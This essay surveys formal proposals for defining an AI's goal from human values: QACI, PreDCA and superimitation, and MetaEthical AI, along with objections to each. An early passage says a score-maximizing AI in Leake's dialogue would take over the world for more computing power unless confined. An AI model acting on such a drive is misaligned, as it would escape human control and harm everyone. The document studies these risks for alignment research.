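A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asks what would stop the AI from making a catastrophic mistake before it understands the goal well enough. The post's author expects an AI to be less prone to overconfidence than humans are, but is only 60% confident of this and would not risk the universe on it. They also suggest adapting a "Hippocratic principle" to QACI as a further safeguard.

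Leake relies on confining the AI, because the AI in the dialogue is designed only to maximize its score and would, if it could, take over the world to get more computing power for its guesses. The programmers must therefore make its chosen action its only way of influencing the world. This is hard to reconcile with another of Leake's replies, that an AI unsure about human behaviour could ask people, since a confined AI can't ask anyone. Leake considers giving it access to the internet as part of its observations but concludes that security concerns probably rule this out. The AI would then have to rely on what the programmers had stored for it in advance.

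The definition also needs an AI that accepts a formula as its goal. Developers train language models on text and on ratings of their output. A model trained this way can reason about the QACI formula, but putting the formula in its instructions doesn't make it pursue a high score above everything else. Leake doesn't explain how to build an AI that would, and considers work on the problem too dangerous to publish. She also argues that the lack of a published method is little evidence of how hard it is to find one, because if one had been published, people would have died soon afterward. Even if she is right, that is no reason to think the problem can be solved in time.

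A commenter on Leake's dialogue objects that the plan demands so much of the AI that it would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all. The commenter would prefer a system whose capabilities people could increase gradually, and only as far as necessary. Scoring actions instead of worlds helps a little, since a weaker AI could choose a modest action such as printing advice. But it would still have to understand the score well enough to know that the advice was good.

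### Orthogonal and the state of the project

Leake and Persson developed this mathematics in 2023 at Orthogonal, a European non-profit research organization. Orthogonal works on *formal-goal alignment*, which Leake divides into designing a mathematical goal that is safe to maximize and building an AI that maximizes it. QACI belongs to the first part. In its founding announcement, Orthogonal called QACI its "foremost agenda for the moment" and expected significant progress on alignment within "months to years".

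It is unclear how far the work has advanced since then. *The formal goal is a pointer* still described "lots of problems with QACI" in 2024. In March 2026, Leake's Alignment Forum profile described her as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, and Orthogonal's donation page included a request for money to hire researchers and run a fellowship. Both are undated, so they don't establish whether anyone was working on QACI in 2025 or 2026. A lack of public results wouldn't show that work had stopped, because Leake planned, in *Orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*, to be cautious about releasing research that could make AI more capable, and considered unlisted posts a reasonable default.

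## Inferring values from a physical model of people: Kosoy and Ku

Christiano's definition and QACI both get their answer from a person who deliberates. Other researchers have tried to calculate people's values from a description of those people. The main obstacle is that a person's behaviour is compatible with many different goals.

### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out goals from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic, so a method that allows for them has to infer how people go wrong as well as what they want.

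Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two functions. A *reward function* $R$ scores each action in each situation. A *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill and bias. Together they produce the person's *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

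$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose an observer knows Fred's policy perfectly, and it is always to take the box with the diamond. At least three explanations fit.

| What Fred wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To have diamonds | He takes the option he values most |
| To avoid diamonds | He takes the option he values least |
| Nothing in particular | He would take the diamond whatever he wanted |

A machine that accepted the second explanation would try to keep diamonds away from Fred. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices in every situation.

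In general, for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. A machine also cannot protect Fred by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, there is some reward function by which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause.

A simplicity prior doesn't fix this inference, though it often fixes others like it. Turning the diamond-lover into the diamond-hater takes two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner, so the two descriptions have almost the same length. Some useless explanations are also among the shortest possible. One has a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever Fred does and 0 for anything else. It requires little more than a description of Fred's policy, which every explanation has to reproduce anyway.

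A realistic explanation probably has to be longer. For example, it would have to specify how much irrelevant numbers influence the prices Fred is willing to pay, and why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are close to the shortest in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and support this with evidence from psychology.

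The difficulty arises in Yudkowsky's story of the two boxes. When Fred asks for box A, he may want the diamond and be mistaken about where it is, or he may want an empty box. His volition differs between the two cases even though he makes the same decision. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't learn from observation alone. A formal definition has to include some such assumptions.

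The theorem is about behaviour, but a physical model of Fred's brain also shows how he makes his choices. Vanessa Kosoy and June Ku both use this extra information.

### Finding the programs that the world runs

Kosoy's work inspired QACI's use of a past version of the user. She called her first scheme PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". Under it, the AI looks for agents that could have prevented its creation, decides which of them are human, and pursues their goals.

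The approach starts with hypotheses about the whole universe. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of computations. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running.

For example, someone enters 7 × 8 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 56. If the multiplication program's output were 57 instead, the display would show 57, so the world is running that program. If the display would still show 56, the world would not be running the program there. The AI can apply the same test to a program that describes Fred's decisions. If the program's output were "box B" instead of "box A", Fred would reach for box B.

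"Infra-Bayesian" refers to a way of handling ignorance. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains that she and her colleagues developed the theory for learners that can't assume their environment is among their hypotheses. An AI that is part of the universe can't assume this, because it can't hold a complete model of something that contains itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore include a set of probability distributions, and the AI plans for the worst one in the set.

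### Assigning a goal to a program

The AI next has to determine which of these programs are agents, and what they want. Kosoy's measure compares an agent's success with that of a random policy in the same position:

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big].$$

Here $G$ is the agent's program, $G^*$ is the policy it actually follows, and $\lceil G \rceil$ is the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. $U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi)$ is the utility that would result if a program with policy $\pi$ were inside that boundary instead. The distribution $\xi$ supplies the random policies.

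Suppose Fred chooses between two boxes ten times and gets the diamond every time. If a random policy amounts to tossing a coin for each choice, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well, so $g$ is 10 bits. If Fred gets nine diamonds, 11 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences do at least as well, and $g$ falls to about 6.5 bits.

The probability that the agent has utility function $U$ also depends on how complicated $U$ is:

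$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big]} \;=\; 2^{\,g(G \mid U) - K(U)}.$$

$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $U$, so a more complicated goal has to account for at least one more bit of success for every bit it adds to that length.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula deals with the rival explanations of Fred's behaviour. Suppose that $\xi$ favours simple policies. Describing Fred's whole policy takes 1,000 bits, and describing a goal of getting diamonds takes 100. A random policy has a probability of $2^{-600}$ of getting as many diamonds as he does.

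| Proposed goal | $g$ | $K(U)$ | $g - K(U)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get diamonds | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| Avoid diamonds | About 0 | About 100 | About −100 |
| Nothing: every outcome scores 0 | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Do exactly what Fred does | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 0 |

"Get diamonds" wins easily. "Avoid diamonds" does badly because almost any policy would avoid them better than Fred does.

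This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the formula contains the normative assumption that an agent's goal is something it is unusually good at achieving. That is a sensible starting point, but it can go wrong for the people CEV is meant to help. Suppose Fred desperately wants to stop gambling, keeps failing, and is very good at finding casinos. Because the formula favors goals that a person achieves, it could easily assign him the goal of gambling.

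The choice of $\xi$ also matters. Suppose Fred makes a million yes-or-no choices and $\xi$ gives every sequence of choices the same probability. "Do exactly what Fred does" now has a $g$ of a million bits, but still takes only 1,000 bits to describe. It beats "get diamonds" unless almost no other sequence of choices gets as many diamonds as Fred's. A formalization therefore has to define a random policy, and a natural-looking definition can make the useless explanation win again.

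### Whose goals PreDCA adopts

An agent is a *precursor* of the AI if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run. For example, Fred is a precursor if he could have refused to launch the AI. The test has a problem if a hypothesis already specifies that Fred launched the AI, because supposing that he didn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests using a slightly vaguer hypothesis that leaves Fred's choice open.

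Many other agents would pass the test, including some animals and earlier AI systems. So would anyone simulating the AI's surroundings to deceive it, because they could have chosen not to run the simulation. PreDCA therefore needs a classifier that picks out humans, ignores harmless non-humans, and discards every hypothesis with a hostile precursor. Kosoy suggested that the classifier could use estimates of each agent's intelligence and a very rough model of the human brain, but conceded that she had no concrete plan for making it good enough.

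The AI then follows an aggregate of the human precursors' utility functions. To combine the results from different hypotheses, it could put them on a common scale and add them up, or choose by a vote weighted by each hypothesis's probability. Like QACI, PreDCA relies on people as they were before the AI could influence them.

PreDCA includes many people, but it selects them by their power over the AI's creation, so some of them are long dead. A baby born the week before the launch might not count, because nothing it did could have stopped the launch. CEV, as Arbital describes it, includes the baby but not the dead.

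### From PreDCA to superimitation

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, Kosoy presents *physicalist superimitation*, a successor to PreDCA that she later renamed computational superimitation. A superimitator infers a person's goals from their policy and pursues those goals much more effectively than the person does. Part of its advantage would come from faster hardware.

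This version assumes a single user. The AI starts in a room with Fred, who can see everything it displays, while a camera lets it observe much of what he does. Each affects the other quickly and directly, which isn't true of the AI and any other agent, so the definition can identify Fred by this causal loop. (Kosoy warns that the room had better not contain a second agent, and mentions *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect.) The procedure is then:

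1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents and identify the user.
2. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function from the part of his life before the AI began to influence him.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, scoring each hypothesis by the utility function of its own user.

The definition currently has no way to combine the wishes of different people. Kosoy suggests improving the fourth step with Nash bargaining, but the bargainers would be the possible users in different hypotheses, so this wouldn't combine different people's wishes either. She writes that extending the method to groups is "left as an exercise to the reader". In a footnote, she speculates that this extension may be unnecessary because the AI itself might arrange cooperation between everyone who could have affected its creation.

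In the 2023 procedure, Kosoy relies on a conjecture rather than a classifier to deal with hostile simulators. The conjecture is that two agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. Anyone who simulated the AI's surroundings would also have to simulate Fred, because the AI watches him closely. Fred would then have about as much reason as the AI to believe in the simulation, so the AI wouldn't be acting on a belief he would reject. Kosoy hasn't proved the conjecture, and it applies only to agents that reason about the universe without giving their own position a special status. She says it is unclear whether humans reason this way.

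The measure of agency has also changed, and is now based on finding a goal and a set of beliefs that are short to describe and together make the person's behaviour successful. This fits the story of the boxes, because asking for box A makes sense for someone who wants a diamond and believes it is there.

Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideally rational agent would almost determine its utility function. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested possible repairs. The counterexample changes Fred's utility function so that everything that follows some action he never takes has a utility of 0. Fred still has no reason to take that action, so both functions fit his behaviour equally well. This could be a serious problem for a superintelligence, because the two functions may disagree about the many things it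 can do that Fred never would or could.

Another problem was that the physical framework didn't allow a utility function to count running a program as bad. If suffering is a kind of computation, the AI would have ignored Fred's wish to prevent it. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution", and a follow-up post from April 2025 is about a version without this restriction.

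Kosoy describes superimitation as informal and gives it second priority until the general theory of agents is much further along. Her later publications fit that order. She has posted work on predictions that may name several possible answers, and a paper, with Appel as first author, on how well a learner can do when its models leave some probabilities open. *Stringological sequence prediction I*, also listed among the follow-ups, appeared in April 2026. This work concerns learning and prediction, which the scheme would need, but it doesn't settle how to identify Fred or how to combine his wishes with other people's.

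### MetaEthical AI

June Ku wrote her proposal, MetaEthical AI, as computer code. As input, the code needs a full and fine-grained description of what causes what in the world, including inside the brains of adult humans, and it assumes unlimited computing power. The proposal is exact, although nobody could run it on real people. Ku has invited critics to point to any function in the code that nobody knows how to compute.

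The program first assigns each brain a *decision algorithm*, a description in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of neurons. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure. For every possible input, when one brain state leads to another, the corresponding state of the algorithm must lead to the corresponding next state. Among the matching algorithms, the program favours those that compress the brain's behaviour well and interpret it charitably, as coherent and effective at getting what the person wants.

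Matching the brain's structure rules out many explanations that fit only the behaviour. For example, a planner that ignores all goals won't match a brain that visibly compares options. But structure alone can't rule out the Fred who hates diamonds. Suppose his brain represents the diamond by a strong signal and the empty box by a weak one, and he takes the box with the stronger signal. The signals could represent how much he likes each box, or how much he dislikes it, in which case he always takes the one he dislikes more. His neurons and their connections are the same either way. The program can choose the first interpretation because it assumes that people usually try to get what they want, which is again a normative assumption.

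The program also has to work out what Fred's thoughts are about. Ku starts with sensory states, which refer only to their own occurrence, and builds other concepts from them, such as "whatever causes this sensation and that one". One commenter objected that looking only inside a thermostat wouldn't reveal its goal, because the same thermostat could be warming a room or cooling it, depending on whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that very simple systems refer only to their own states, while people can refer to things outside them because they reason about causes. The distinction is reasonable, but it commits the definition to one side of a long philosophical dispute about how thoughts get their meaning.

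Ku then idealizes each person's values. The program considers possible *continuations* of the person, which are ways their thinking could develop from its present state, and combines the values these continuations reach. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own higher-order norms (their standards for deciding what to value and how to decide) and less to those that introduce unrelated distortions.

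In Yudkowsky's example of Fred and Steve, a continuation in which Fred applies his belief about hatred to his plan would get a lot of weight. Continuations in which he suppresses the belief, or in which a blow to the head changes his personality, would get less. Ku's program therefore does extrapolate. It turns "more the people we wished we were" into a calculation and uses people's own standards to judge the extrapolation, much as CEV's last two clauses require, without needing a simulated Fred to decide how to conduct the process.

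It also includes many people from the start, because the function that computes the AI's goal takes a set of brains as input. The program works out each person's idealized values and then combines them into one goal. A programmer has to write the rule for combining them, and the theorems on combining preferences apply to whichever rule they choose. Someone also has to supply the list of brains. Ku refers to adult brains, so the method leaves out small children, whom Arbital would include, unless someone extends it to them. Because the program idealizes people one by one, it doesn't require them to have "grown up farther together".

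### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, the author of the story about Dr. Evil, asked Ku how her design compared with Christiano's 2012 definition. He liked that Christiano's assumed less about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Ku's design depends on a particular metaethical theory, which Dai didn't find convincing.

The concern is reasonable. If Christiano's simulated Fred has a mistaken theory of ethics, he has centuries to discover the mistake. In Ku's design, part of the theory is in the code, and nobody inside the definition is asked to reconsider it. Ku answered that the AI could check whether its theory matches what people mean by "ought", and that in an ideal world it would start with an adequate theory and revise it into the correct one. It could also show its work and demonstrate its methods on unrelated philosophical problems. These checks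 would help, but the present definition can't rely on the theory correcting itself, because Ku described that as an ideal.

Dai also suspected that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very underdetermined. He thought these views depend a lot on people's surroundings, especially on which views earn them status. He asked what would happen if many people were playing status games that made them want to freeze their moral views and stop reflecting.

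Ku agreed that people's moral views often fail to follow from their norms, because bias and status also influence them. But she said this was no problem for her theory, which considers only the cases where people reason correctly from their norms. A wish to freeze one's views counts for little unless the person's own standards endorse it. She thought status was a bigger problem for Christiano, whose definition simulates the entire person, biases included. His emulations might stagnate, slowly go mad in their strange surroundings, or turn into people whose values no longer reflect the originals'. Ku would not trust any human's morality that far, since even history's most virtuous people had moral flaws that are glaring in hindsight.

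Her reply deals well with a wish to freeze that comes only from social pressure. But if someone's deepest norms really do forbid further reflection, a program that follows those norms has little basis for overruling them. The reply is also less convincing about underdetermination. Nora's views on giving end up at 70% or 30% depending on which argument she hears first. If her norms don't favour either order, both continuations may involve equally correct reasoning. Ku's program still produces an answer by combining the two, but that answer depends on the weights and the method of combination as well as on Nora's norms.

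### Whether inferred values need extrapolation

Kosoy's schemes have no separate extrapolation step. They infer the goals a person has before the AI begins to influence that person. But a program for Fred specifies what he would do in every situation, including those in which he has thought for a long time. In an earlier discussion with Christiano, Kosoy argued that a good inference method would therefore recover what long deliberation would reveal, without anyone having to design the deliberation.

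Her example is a patient who is 90% sure that homeopathy works but knows the result of a clinical trial that favoured conventional medicine. He takes the homeopathic pill if he has to choose at once, but may take the conventional one if he has time to think about what the trial means. A single goal, to take whichever pill works, explains both choices. An AI that infers this goal and knows more about medicine will give him the conventional pill, even if he almost always chooses the homeopathic one.

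This argument works for errors of fact and logic, including the diamond and glass of bleach examples, so it does much of what "knew more" and "thought faster" are meant to do. It also avoids some of the arbitrary choices in extrapolation, because nobody has to decide how long Fred should reflect or what he should read.

Christiano doubted that people have a fixed goal that they pursue imperfectly. A person might consist of several interacting processes with different goals, and their preferences might change over time or with the available options. People also have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and how they resolve these conflicts may depend on the path their reflection takes. He asked what the method would infer from the behaviour of a committee. Kosoy answered that if the committee never chooses an option when another would be better for every member, a weighted sum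 of the members' utility functions fits its choices. Christiano replied that hardly any real committee has reached such an efficient compromise, so one would first have to work out how its members would resolve their differences. Working out how a person would resolve their conflicting desires is extrapolation.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy defends the simpler picture. She argues that people who learn they have behaved irrationally usually try to behave differently, which suggests that the irrationality wasn't part of what they wanted. She also argues that it makes no sense to call an AI "aligned" or "safe" unless people have at least roughly definite values. Astronomers likewise talk about the sun's centre of mass, although nobody could say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person does contain several agents, she thinks they may still cooperate well enough to behave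 like a single agent.

The comparison with the sun shows that a concept can be useful without being perfectly sharp. But the fuzziness of the sun's edge hardly affects where its centre is, whereas a small difference in how Nora reflects can move her from 30% to 70%. It is also hard to separate mistakes from values when nearly everyone makes the same mistakes. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* suggests that biases may be so numerous and systematic that even a very capable method would mistake some of a civilization's quirks for its values. For example, a man who grew up among slaveholders might run a plantation skilfully all his life and never feel that anything was wrong. A formula that infers his goals from what he is good at achieving could include slavery among them. CEV depends instead on what he would think if he knew more and had grown up further with other people, including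 the slaves.

Defenders of inferred values can reply that a correct utility function already includes the wish to reflect. Suppose Nora now favours giving 50% to strangers but cares more about getting the answer right. Her utility function might assign 0.6 to a world that locks in 50%, and 0.9 to one where she has time to think and then acts on her conclusion. An AI that maximizes this function will let her think. If she also wants other people to take part in her reflection, the function assigns a higher value to worlds where they do. On this view, a separate extrapolation step is unnecessary if Nora already wants it, and would be imposed on her if she doesn't.

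This is a strong defence if the inference is perfect, but Kosoy's formula might miss people's wish to reflect. They seldom act on that wish, so it explains little of their behaviour. If including it makes the utility function 200 bits longer but accounts for only 150 more bits of success, $g - K(U)$ falls by 50 and the formula ranks the function without it higher. Ku's program is less prone to this error because it looks for higher-order norms directly.

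Even a perfect inference can find only the values a person already has. If Nora wants to follow the conclusions she would reach after "good reflection", her utility function has to distinguish good reflection from brainwashing, and specify which arguments she should hear and when she should stop reflecting. She may never have settled these questions. Her values would then leave open the same choices that CEV did, and whoever wrote the inference rule would have made those choices for her.
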